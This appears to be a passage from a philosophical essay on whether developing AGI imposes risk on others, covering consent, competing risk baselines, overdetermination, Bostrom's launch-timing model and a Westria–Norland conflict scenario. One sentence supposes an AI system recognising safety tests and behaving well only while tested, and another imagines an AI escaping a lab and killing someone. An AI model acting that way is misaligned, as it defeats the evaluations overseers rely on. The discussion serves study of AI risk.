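The taxi at the drawbridge is nearly as simple, because if a passenger says no, the others lose only five minutes. But nobody can avoid the effects of a superintelligence, and one person's refusal to allow it would decide for everyone else.

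Häggström quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on why informed consent does not suit cases like this. In Hansson's view, a procedure is not informed consent if it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström thinks that giving everyone this right over large projects would stop technological progress and the wealth it creates. He thinks the closest parallel to superhuman AI may be geoengineering, where P.-H. Wong has examined the same problem.

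The danger of extinction is only one of Häggström's reasons for asking for democratic consent instead. He expects even a successful AGI project to cause havoc in the labour market and transform the rest of society, and he thinks doing this without a clear mandate would be unjust. Even a fair election would not meet Hansson's standard for informed consent, because the losing side could not opt out. A majority would need some other claim to authority over the people it outvoted.

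### What people can still demand

People who cannot block a project may still have a right to know how dangerous it is, to hear the reasons for it, to have the evidence independently checked and to object before anyone makes a final decision. These rights would not prevent ordinary activities. In most countries a driver must pass a test, maintain the brakes and carry insurance, although no pedestrian has consented to the journey. A driver who sincerely believes that 100 miles an hour is safe must still obey the speed limit.

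Häggström recounts that some physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and that three of them looked into it. Their report found this very unlikely but called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb in July 1945 anyway. Their investigation was a weak safeguard, because the three physicists were checking their own side's work and the public knew nothing about it. Someone can criticise that safeguard without believing that every person on Earth should have had a veto.

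A defender of step 5 could find some support in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015). It argues that when an act might harm others, a requirement of harm cannot separate good risks from bad ones, and that people who think otherwise confuse how the act looked beforehand with how it turned out. The paper contrasts this requirement with asking whether the actor broke a duty of care. The defender could answer that deciding how much care is due also means comparing gains and losses, since a driver should slow down when the accidents avoided matter more than the time lost.

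Even if that is correct, it explains only how to decide what care requires, not whether each driver may do the comparison alone and act on the answer. Step 5 also requires the premise that people without a veto have no other claim over how someone decides to put them at risk. The paralysis problem gives no reason to believe this.

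## Choosing what AGI risk is compared with

A company could accept all of these demands and still deny that it puts anyone at risk. Its executives might say that AGI is coming whatever they do, and that people are safer if a careful company builds it. Critics who accuse the company of imposing a grave risk compare its project with a world in which nobody builds AGI. The two sides could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the company increases or reduces the risk.

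### Four baselines

An act imposes a risk if it makes harm more likely than it would otherwise have been. "Otherwise" can refer to at least four things:

- The present baseline is the world as it is now, with today's diseases, dangers and AI systems continuing unchanged.
- The no-AGI baseline is a future in which nobody builds AGI but ordinary progress continues, so medicine keeps improving at something like its usual pace.
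- The expected baseline is the future that is likely if one particular actor steps aside, given what its rivals will then do.
- The moral baseline is a world in which everyone acts as they should.

In the earlier case, a woman dies of a cancer that AGI would have cured. If governments had halted AGI, whether she could complain about the halt would depend on the baseline. On the present baseline, the halt left her no worse off, because today's medicine could not have saved her. On the no-AGI baseline, she may have a complaint if the halt also slowed ordinary research, because some of the AI research that the draft treaty would outlaw might have helped chemists find her a drug. On the expected baseline, the halt deprived her of a cure that was probably coming. On the moral baseline, she has a complaint only if somebody ought to have been building AGI.

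### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a catastrophe has a 12% chance of happening if a lab called X builds AGI first, a 20% chance if X's only rival does, and a 2% chance if nobody does, because of other dangers such as nuclear war. If X abstains, there is a 75% chance that the rival builds AGI anyway. The chance of catastrophe is then

0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 2% = 15.5%.

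On the no-AGI baseline, X adds 10 percentage points of risk by building, raising it from 2% to 12%. On the expected baseline, X lowers the risk by 3.5 points, from 15.5% to 12%. The present baseline gives roughly the same answer as the no-AGI baseline if today's other dangers stay as they are. The moral baseline can't be applied until someone decides what the labs ought to do. If both ought to abstain, X adds 10 points. If the safer lab ought to build, X adds nothing because it is doing its duty.

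Someone who only wants to know whether X should build or abstain could ignore the choice of baseline and compare the risk if X builds (12%) with the risk if X abstains (15.5%). Building is 3.5 percentage points safer whichever baseline is used. The baseline matters when people ask who is imposing a risk on whom, as anyone who talks about rights or consent must.

Now suppose the rival has the same beliefs with the roles reversed. It thinks the chance of catastrophe is 12% if it builds AGI first and 20% if X does, and it expects X to go ahead with 75% probability if it abstains. Each lab can then claim that by building AGI it reduces the risk by 3.5 percentage points. They can't both be right about which of them would build AGI more safely. But they agree that the risk would be only 2% if both abstained, so by either lab's figures the race makes catastrophe at least six times as likely.

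In its sum, X also assumes that it will win. If both labs race and each has an even chance of finishing first, the risk on X's own figures is 16%, slightly higher than if X had abstained. Racing reduces the risk only if X has more than a 56% chance of winning, and the two labs cannot both have that. These figures don't account for any safety work the labs skip to stay ahead.

The 75% figure is also doubtful, since the rival may be building largely because X is. If X's withdrawal lowered the rival's chance of building to 55%, the risk would fall to 11.9%, and X would do better to stop even if it were certain to win. X could also offer to stop if the rival did. Even if a failed offer left X no better off than abstaining, making the offer would be better than building if it had slightly more than a one-in-four chance of success.

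### "Someone else would do it anyway"

A lab that uses the expected baseline relies on replaceability, the idea that an act does no harm if someone else would have done the same thing. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder invented a case that tests this idea, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* retells it. An assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan knows this, fires, and kills Victor instantly.

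Victor would have died anyway, so on the expected baseline Sassan made him no worse off. Yet Howard-Snyder writes that "a clearer case of killing is impossible to find". She similarly argues that a Gestapo torturer is no less guilty just because a colleague would have taken over if he had stayed at home with a sore throat.

If X's figures are right, it has a better excuse than Sassan, because it lowers everyone's chance of dying while Sassan does nothing for Victor. To make the cases more alike, suppose Baxter is a sadist who would kill Victor slowly, so that a bullet from Sassan spares Victor something worse. It would still matter whether Sassan came to spare Victor pain or to kill him regardless. In Howard-Snyder's story, Sassan could turn his gun on Baxter, but he dismisses the thought because he wants Victor dead. We can similarly test a lab's excuse by asking whether it would stop if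 its rivals provably stopped. If it would carry on, it cannot give its rivals as the reason it builds.

Suppose two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. His death is overdetermined, meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Each gunman can truthfully say that his shot made no difference. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, several labs that each excuse themselves by pointing to the others could all be acting wrongly.

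Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, found a flaw in this reply. He imagines that the *Journal of Over-Determination* has just rejected his paper after two bad reviews, when one would have been enough. If the reviewers had not both recommended rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. So the pair of reviews made no more difference than either review did. The pair seems to make a difference only because people switch, without saying so, to imagining that neither reviewer objected.

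Petersson would say that neither gunman harms the victim, in the sense of leaving him worse off, but that each may still act wrongly and share responsibility for the death. In an earlier paper, *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Petersson (2004) traced the wrong to what each act tends to cause. A bullet on its way to someone's heart is part of how he dies, even if another bullet arrives at the same time.

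He also distinguishes accomplices from strangers who happen to fire at the same time. If one accomplice had not acted, quite possibly the other would not have either, so it is natural to compare what they did with a world in which both stayed at home. Labs that race because they fear one another are closer to accomplices than to strangers, even without an agreement. To that extent, the fair comparison for the group is the 2% world in which all of them stop.

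### Two ways to be stuck

Parfit (1988) changed his mind in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, writing that the mistake had been his own and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does together. It is enough to look at each person's act and what that person had reason to believe. If two gunmen fire without knowing about each other, each has attempted murder. If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each did wrong in making the agreement, because it made the other more likely to fire.

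The draft also describes two ways a group can be stuck with a bad result. Parfit pictures better outcomes as higher ground. In a "flat valley", nobody can climb or fall by moving alone. On a "lower peak", anyone who moves alone ends up lower, although everyone could reach a higher peak by moving together.

People often defend AGI development as if these were the same. A lab that says AGI will arrive and be equally dangerous with or without it is in a flat valley. Parfit's advice there is to do what would be best if everyone did it. Doing so cannot make things worse, and it will help if there is any chance that enough others will join in. So at least a lab that cares only about the danger has a reason to stop if someone else would do exactly the same thing.

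A lab needs the stronger claim that someone else would do it worse. It is then on a lower peak, like X and its rival with their mirror-image beliefs, and stopping alone may be a mistake. Parfit thinks two people can get off a lower peak fairly easily if both want the best result and know this about each other. The best result is the obvious target, so each can expect the other to aim for it. They fail if, for instance, a "credible joker" has told each that the other will do the wrong thing. An executive who keeps assuring the public that China will never stop has much the same effect if the assurance is false. If it is true, the lab is stuck on the lower peak until somebody persuades China to stop.

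### Whether harm has a direction

So far, everyone has assumed that the builder endangers the public and not the other way round. The economist Ronald Coase rejected that kind of assumption for disputes between neighbours in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. Restraining the confectioner, as most people would want to, would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner. Coase therefore thought the question was which of them should be allowed to harm the other, and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

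He also argued that, if bargaining costs nothing, the law's choice between the two parties affects who pays but not how much harm is done. Suppose a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping the steer costs him $3. If it does not, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it means giving up $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him.

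Applied to AGI, this is very close to the symmetry claim. Building endangers the public, stopping deprives developers and patients, and the only remaining question is which loss is greater. The public's right not to face extinction would then be just one consideration among others, including the developer's profits.

However, the end of the world is much harder to bargain over than a steer, because eight billion people cannot negotiate with a lab at no cost. Coase himself says it is necessary to know whether the rancher is liable, because someone has to settle which rights each side starts with. Those rights matter a great deal for AGI. A lab must buy people's permission if they start with a right to be safe. But if the lab starts with a right to build, people must pay it to stop, and most of them could not afford to.

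The American legal scholar Richard Epstein has argued since the 1970s that causation has a direction. He defends strict liability, under which people who cause harm must pay for it even if they were careful. *Epsteinian Torts*, a review of his textbook, contrasts Coase's approach with one that looks for an "invader" and an "invadee". On the second approach, the confectioner is the invader because his vibrations entered the doctor's rooms and nothing physical went the other way. In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, Epstein maintains against his critics that a rigorous idea of causation can support strict liability, both in logic and in practice.

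If an AI escapes from a laboratory in California and kills a man in Nairobi, a causal chain runs from the laboratory to his death, but his wish to stay alive does not cause the laboratory's destruction. A theory that cannot account for this difference is incomplete.

But direction doesn't always favour the people who want a halt. A missile that destroys a data centre also travels from one party to another, and so do police officers who carry away a lab's chips. Defenders of these actions will say that they repel an invasion the lab had already begun, like tackling a gunman before he fires. This may be a good answer, but it assumes that the lab had no right to do what it was doing, which can't be inferred from the missile's direction.

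According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Warren Quinn had a deeper reason to resist reducing rights to comparisons of gains and losses. If others may injure or kill a man whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his own body, which seems to belong to the community. Step 5 of the argument has this consequence for everyone alive because it counts only expected harm.

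### Stopping the surgeon

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot explained the difference by picturing harm as a sequence of events. On her account, people do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would have stopped, and they only allow harm if they fail to stop it or if they remove something that would have stopped it. A lab whose AI kills people has started a sequence, while a lab that abstains, and so never cures anyone's cancer, has failed to stop one that was already running.

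A forced halt is much harder to classify. If a gunman stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the disease killed the patient, but hardly anyone would say that the gunman merely let it happen. Opponents of a halt argue that governments would be doing the same to every patient AGI could have saved. Abstaining is different, because nobody accuses a scientist of harming patients by retiring a year before she would have discovered a cure.

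On Foot's account, the gunman only allows harm, since he removes an obstacle to the disease. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Jeff McMahan describes someone who leaps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere, and then an enemy of the falling person pulls the net away. McMahan counts this as killing. In his view, a person who withdraws protection merely allows harm only if they provided it themselves and it either needs more effort from them or is not yet working.

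A government that shuts a private lab did not provide the lab's future cures, so by McMahan's test it does harm to the patients. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is worse than allowing harm when the person who withholds what the victims need does not own it. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a middle category, which they treat as less serious than doing harm but more serious than allowing it.

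So the supporters of a forced halt probably can't say that they would only be letting patients die. They can point out that the net was already in place and the jumper already falling, whereas a cure from AGI is still a hope. This weakens the comparison, but step 2 of the argument still holds. Closing the labs by force would need a serious justification.

A halt may well be justifiable, because the surgeon story leaves out everyone else in the hospital. Suppose the operation has a 12% chance of blowing up the building. A guard who stops it still prevents a rescue, and the patient still dies. But the people on the other wards never agreed to that risk, and most of us would want the guard to step in, at least once the surgeon had ignored a warning. If the chance of an explosion were one in a billion, we would condemn the guard for stepping in. The distinction between doing and allowing affects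 how much justification a halt needs, but the size of the danger determines whether it has enough.

### Favouring the present

Supporters of a halt may also be accused of simply preferring what they are used to. There is good evidence that people do prefer the familiar. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with the more reliable supply chose to keep what they had, and under 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% preferred their own less reliable service, and under 6% preferred the more reliable one.

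Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. Someone who thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad results overall, and that decreasing it would too, should explain why the present amount is best. Most possible amounts are not the best one, so it would be a coincidence if the present amount were. Bostrom and Ord used the test on people who object to making humans more intelligent but would be equally alarmed by a plan to make them less intelligent.

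We can ask the same about AI. If more capable systems would make the world worse, would less capable ones make it better? Some supporters of a halt can say yes. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs smaller than some that companies have already completed, so they are not defending the status quo. Supporters who would answer no must explain why AI should stop near its current level.

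They have some good explanations to choose from. Bostrom and Ord accept that the expense and disruption of changing can justify staying put, as they may for Americans who have never adopted the metric system, and that it can be prudent to avoid a change if the possible losses outweigh the gains. They also concede that their reversal test is less decisive for very large changes, because a local optimum is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. Going from today's AI to superintelligence would be such a change.

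They would reply that uncertainty also includes unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. Its members could not have foreseen music, poetry or jokes, so they would have underrated the benefits. Bostrom, who now likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, still thinks people underrate what they lose by waiting. But the tribe was deciding whether to become cleverer itself, whereas AGI developers propose to build something cleverer than humans. If the tribe waited, it could also reconsider the next year, but it could not reverse its own extinction.

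The test applies only to beliefs about which results would be best, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether there are other kinds of moral constraints. Someone may believe that people have a right to keep the lives they have now but no comparable right to cures that nobody has invented. That person favours the present baseline for a moral reason, and a survey about electricity does not show that the reason is a bad one.

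### Which baselines support the symmetry claim

The table applies each baseline to lab X and to a halt that governments impose on everyone by force. It uses the invented figures from the worked example and assumes that X would win the race.

| Baseline | Lab X builds AGI | Governments force a global halt |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Adds about 10 points of risk | Costs developers their work and chips, and may start a war |
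| No-AGI | Adds 10 points of risk | The same, plus any ordinary medical progress that the ban slows |
| Expected | Removes 3.5 points of risk | Takes away cures that were probably coming and may start a war, but removes most of the risk from AGI |
| Moral | Depends on whether X ought to build | Depends on whether anyone ought to build |

The symmetry claim works only if both columns show a grave imposition in the same row. People who find the claim obvious have often combined columns from two different rows. They say that building adds a terrible risk, which is true compared with a world without AGI, and that a halt takes away people's cures, which is true compared with a world where AGI is on its way. But on the no-AGI baseline the patients lose little, and on the expected baseline X reduces the risk. Neither row is symmetrical on risk and cures, and the two rows favour opposite sides.

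The danger of war could make the present and no-AGI rows symmetrical. Missile strikes on a nuclear power's data centres might kill hundreds of millions of people, which would be a grave risk on any baseline. A treaty that every capable state signed willingly would carry much less of this danger. So the symmetry claim is strongest against the most violent halt and weak against the negotiated halt that most campaigners want.

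Frances Kamm, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, offers a rule that probably doesn't settle which row is right. She holds that the baseline for telling doing from allowing is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, which seems to select the expected baseline. But she makes an exception for overdetermined harms, and a race in which several labs would each build AGI without the others is very likely a case of overdetermined harm.

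The expected baseline looks like a forecast, which a lab needs when deciding what to do. But it becomes a moral standard when the lab uses it to show that it wrongs nobody. The lab then treats its rival's recklessness as a fact to plan around rather than a wrong the rival could stop committing. The rival can treat the lab's conduct the same way, which would leave nobody responsible for the race.

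The forecast also depends on when we make it. Suppose X's founding frightened the rival into starting its own AGI programme. X has made the world more dangerous if we measure from the day before it opened, but it makes the world safer by winning if we measure from today. There seems to be good reason not to let a company choose the date, because it could improve its excuse by provoking its competitors.

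The other baselines also depend on moral judgements, the moral baseline by definition. Anyone who uses the present or no-AGI baseline assumes that people are entitled to protection from a new danger but not to a new benefit. That view is common, and Quinn's argument about who owns a person's body gives it some support, but Barnett and Andreessen would reject it.

A defender of step 5 might respond by giving up baselines and simply choosing the option with the lowest expected harm. This policy is coherent and would leave the ranking of the options unchanged, but it treats a death that someone causes as no worse than one they fail to prevent, and it gives people no special claim to their own lives. Those are also moral judgements, and they are much more controversial than the belief that Sassan murdered Victor.

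## Bostrom's comparison of launching and waiting

The most developed attempt to estimate the expected harm of each option is Bostrom's 2026 working paper on when to launch superintelligence. He compares launching now, launching later and never launching by the years of life each would give to people alive today. If that measure is neutral, two people who agree about the probabilities should also agree about what to do.

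### A patient with a failing heart

Bostrom claims that no path is free of risk. Without superintelligence, people will keep dying of disease and old age, and other new technologies may pose extinction risks of their own. Superintelligence could kill everyone, but it could also remove most of these threats. He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, since someone who declines to play is safe.

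Bostrom prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that accumulates. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on the day, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

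### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. If a launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about one in 1,400, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

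(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

So *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This limit is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence raised life expectancy by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, launching would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The general formula is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 33% limit would rise to 67%.

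### Waiting for safer AI

A developer can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom models this by letting the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. It follows from his equations that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks. Before then, another year of safety work gains more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths costs. The faster safety improves, the lower the risk that is worth holding out for.

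| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Some of these waits are much too short, because the model's death rate is too high. A constant rate of one in 40 would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. By Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day, the real number is about 62 million, since most people alive today are still far from old age. With the real death rate in his formula, the eight-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. The right answer is probably a little shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it is still far longer than eight months.

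Safety may also improve unevenly. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use its help. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and would carry a 20% risk if launched today. The risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70% a year for a few months and 25% a year for another year. In the model, the best choice is to pause for about nine months once AGI exists. If developers could also shorten the first five years, the best choice would be to reach AGI as fast as possible and then pause for about 16 months, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

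He then adds safety tests. The developer does not know how dangerous its system is and at first treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut its risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk from 15% to 17%.

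These tests are not very sensitive, but a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail them. That assumption would break if a system could recognise a test and behave well during it. Bostrom points out that testing is also useless if the developer intends to launch regardless of the results.

### The same facts with different values

In all the results in the table above, a year of life counts equally whenever it comes. But people often care less about the distant future, and Bostrom also runs his models with a discount rate of 3% a year. At that rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 expected years are worth about 33. With this discounting, launching now beats never launching only if the risk is below 44%.

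He also allows that extra years may matter less to people who already expect many. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The next table applies his formulas to four ways of valuing the same 40 and 1,400 years.

| How the years count | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% |
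| 3% yearly discount | 44% |
| 3% discount, with life twice as good after a launch | 72% |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, and extra years matter less to people who have many | 61% |

The first and second rows differ only in the value placed on a distant year, and the assumptions about AI are the same in both.

These choices matter much less when safety is improving quickly. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is between 1.9 and 2.6 years in all four cases.

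He also considers prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. He thinks this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and, on average, less time to wait. But the result depends on who counts as worse off. What he calls the "full cup" view holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer than that adds little. Young people's interests would then count for more, and the best wait would be significantly longer.

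Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue long lives when they associate old age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to keep living, but it does not show whether a tenth century of life for one person matters as much as a child's chance of reaching 70.

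An average can also hide conflicts between people. Suppose that superintelligence would add 20 years to every life but has a 50% chance of killing everyone. A launch raises the life expectancy of a patient with two years left to 11 years, but cuts that of a child with 75 years left to under 48. Bostrom accepts that different groups have different interests. He adds that an old person might want to wait for a grandchild's sake and a young person might want to hurry for a parent's. He guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

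### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in this paper and considers only the interests of people who already exist. He therefore counts extinction as eight billion early deaths and gives no weight to the loss of later generations. This is surprising because in 2003 he argued that even a very long delay to new technology could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, since so many people might live in the future.

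In the forum debate that followed Bostrom's paper, one commenter asked how much the best launch date would change if people cared even a little about future generations. The commenter re-ran the model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Every launch in the original table was delayed by at least four years. People who made this sacrifice would still expect to live about 1,000 years. The commenter also found a misprint in the original table, where one wait of 14.3 years should be about 31.4.

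Critics disagreed about whether people care about the distant future. One imagined that everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, and was sure that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe. By Bostrom's measure, nothing would be lost. Another commenter replied that birth rates are falling and that voters mostly argue about the present, and cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. This is reasonable evidence against the idea that most people value future generations as highly as their own. But the re-run requires only a 10% sacrifice, and many parents already give up far more for their children.

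Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, so it is worth studying separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Both replies are fair defenses of the paper as a study of one moral view, but neither gives a reason to treat that view as neutral.

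### What people actually want

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even existing people want things that life-years do not measure. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he had left for later work.

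Someone can prefer a shorter life in a familiar world to a 1,000-year life in a strange one without having miscalculated. A model that counts the longer life as better overrules that preference. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls it a kind of paternalism to say that people are confused and really want what the model recommends. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He did not run a survey, so this is only a guess, but Bostrom has no survey on this point either.

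Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill a random 97% of people would be slightly better than leaving everyone alone, provided the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because people would have an average of 42 years left instead of 40. Nearly everyone would find such a launch monstrous. When a commenter raised this case, Bostrom replied that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy and that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on that basis. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from letting technology advance, even if both had the same consequences by the chosen measures.

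This is a sensible reply, but a defender of step 5 cannot use it, because if two options with equal expected harm can differ morally, then something other than expected harm counts.

### Nobody controls the date

Bostrom does not claim to have found the right policy. In a section on the "theory of second best", he points out that nobody can simply set the date of superintelligence, and that attempting a good delay could produce a bad one. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. A pause that exempted national security could move AI research into the military, where the public would know less about it.

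Bostrom also thinks a temporary pause could become permanent, because on each new launch date the people in charge might decide to wait a little longer. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current lead is only a few months.

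For these reasons he says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote it as a case for acceleration anyway, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. Häggström, who is much angrier about the same problem, accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse, since he can always tell critics that he was only working out what one moral view implies. This seems too harsh, because the disclaimers are clear. Still, Bostrom says without qualification in the abstract that superintelligence is like surgery and unlike Russian roulette, and many readers will remember that rather than the disclaimers.

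### Who is the patient?

Häggström's other main complaint is that the paper contains "not a word about consent", which is strange for an argument built around surgery. Even if an operation has a 90% chance of giving a patient 20 more years, the surgeon still needs the patient's consent. The patient may refuse for reasons the surgeon finds foolish, and a surgeon who operates anyway has committed assault even if the patient recovers.

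Bostrom accepts this. In the debate he said that the heart patient presumably makes the final decision and that a risk analysis can inform it. He thinks we can study the consequences of each option without settling who ought to choose. But he expects the real decision to come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate", so he asks what different people might do to improve it at the margin.

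With superintelligence, it is hard to say who the patient is. If each person is a patient, there are eight billion of them, some dying and others healthy, and a single operation would be performed on them all at once. No hospital would let a surgeon operate on a whole ward just because doing so would raise the ward's average life expectancy. If the patient is humanity as a whole, somebody has to speak for it, and we need to know what gives them that authority. Häggström's answer is a solid majority of the world's population.

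Surgeons may sometimes operate on an unconscious patient without consent, because the patient cannot answer and will die if the surgeons wait. Humanity is in a different position, although a developer might point out that it has no single voice and that people die every day. People can vote, protest and answer surveys, and because superintelligence does not exist yet, asking them now need not delay it. The developer also differs from an ordinary surgeon in being one of the patients and in having a great deal to gain. Bostrom notes that some people may want an early launch for profit, influence or glory.

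To apply step 5 and compare only expected harms, an actor must decide which lives count, how much later years matter, and whether never receiving a life is as bad as having one taken away. The last question is the problem of baselines again. Suppose two executives both put the risk of extinction at 50% and expect no progress on safety, but one counts all years equally and the other discounts them by 3% a year. Under Bostrom's formulas, the first should launch immediately and the second should never launch. Better forecasts would not resolve this difference, because it comes from how the executives value later years.

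This does not refute the view that only results matter, because a consequentialist can reply that one set of values is correct and everyone should use it. But an executive who relies on this reply is choosing values for eight billion people, many of whom hold different ones. Those who disagree can ask what entitles the executive to choose for them, which is the question of legitimacy that step 5 was supposed to remove.

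Step 5 is stronger where people with very different values would rank the options the same. If the risk is 20% and halves every year, launching immediately is a mistake under all four ways of counting years, and concern for future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Unlike launching at a 50% risk, waiting in that situation does not require an actor to impose controversial values on anyone.

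## Actors who rely on their own estimates

Even actors who share all their values can go to war because they disagree about probabilities, and steps 6 and 7 of the argument permit each of them to fight.

### A lab and two governments

Suppose three actors all want to keep expected deaths as low as possible, and each sincerely believes its own estimates. A lab in the fictional country of Westria is close to building AGI, and another country, Norland, wants it stopped. For simplicity, all three actors count only deaths from AGI and from war, and they agree that a war between the two countries would kill two billion people.

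The lab puts the chance that its AGI will kill everyone at 5%. If the lab stops, it expects a careless rival in Westria to take its place, with a 15% chance of killing everyone.

Norland thinks any AGI has an 80% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. It believes that bombing Westria's labs would end the danger but carry a 25% risk of war.

Westria's government puts the risk from AGI at only 4% and worries more about war. If it leaves the labs undefended, it expects Norland to bomb them, and it sees a 40% chance that public anger would then force it to retaliate. If it promises in advance to retaliate, it thinks Norland will probably back down. It estimates that this would leave a 10% chance of war, plus the 4% risk from AGI.

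| Actor | Expected deaths if it holds back | Expected deaths if it acts | What step 7 permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | 1.2 billion | 400 million | Building AGI |
| Norland | 6.4 billion | 500 million | Bombing the labs |
| Westria | 800 million | About 500 million | Defending the labs |

The same rule permits them to resist one another. When Norland hears Westria's promise, it raises its estimate of the chance of war from 25% to 90%. Bombing would now cause 1.8 billion expected deaths, still far below 6.4 billion, so Norland prepares to attack. The lab moves its work to hidden sites, where it can do less safety testing, and its estimate of the risk doubles to 10%. That means 800 million expected deaths, still fewer than if the rival won, so the lab continues working.

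Norland now thinks its bombs have only a 50% chance of working. It attacks although it estimates that doing so carries a 40% chance of extinction and will probably cause a war even if humanity survives, for a total of about 4.3 billion expected deaths.

Westria could have avoided some of this if it had known that Norland would not back down. By its own figures, it should then have withdrawn the promise and accepted a 40% chance of war instead of 90%. But Norland would then have gotten its way because it held the most extreme estimate, which made it the hardest to deter, and nobody would have checked whether 80% was reasonable.

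### No guidance, and a worse result

There are two complaints about a rule that permits all of this. One is that it doesn't settle who should give way. That isn't a contradiction, since a chess coach can teach both players to win. But people ask about legitimacy because they want to know whose decision should stand, and under this rule each party concludes that its own should. A defender of step 7 could reply that at most one of the three has the right estimates and that this one should prevail, but each already believes its own estimates are right.

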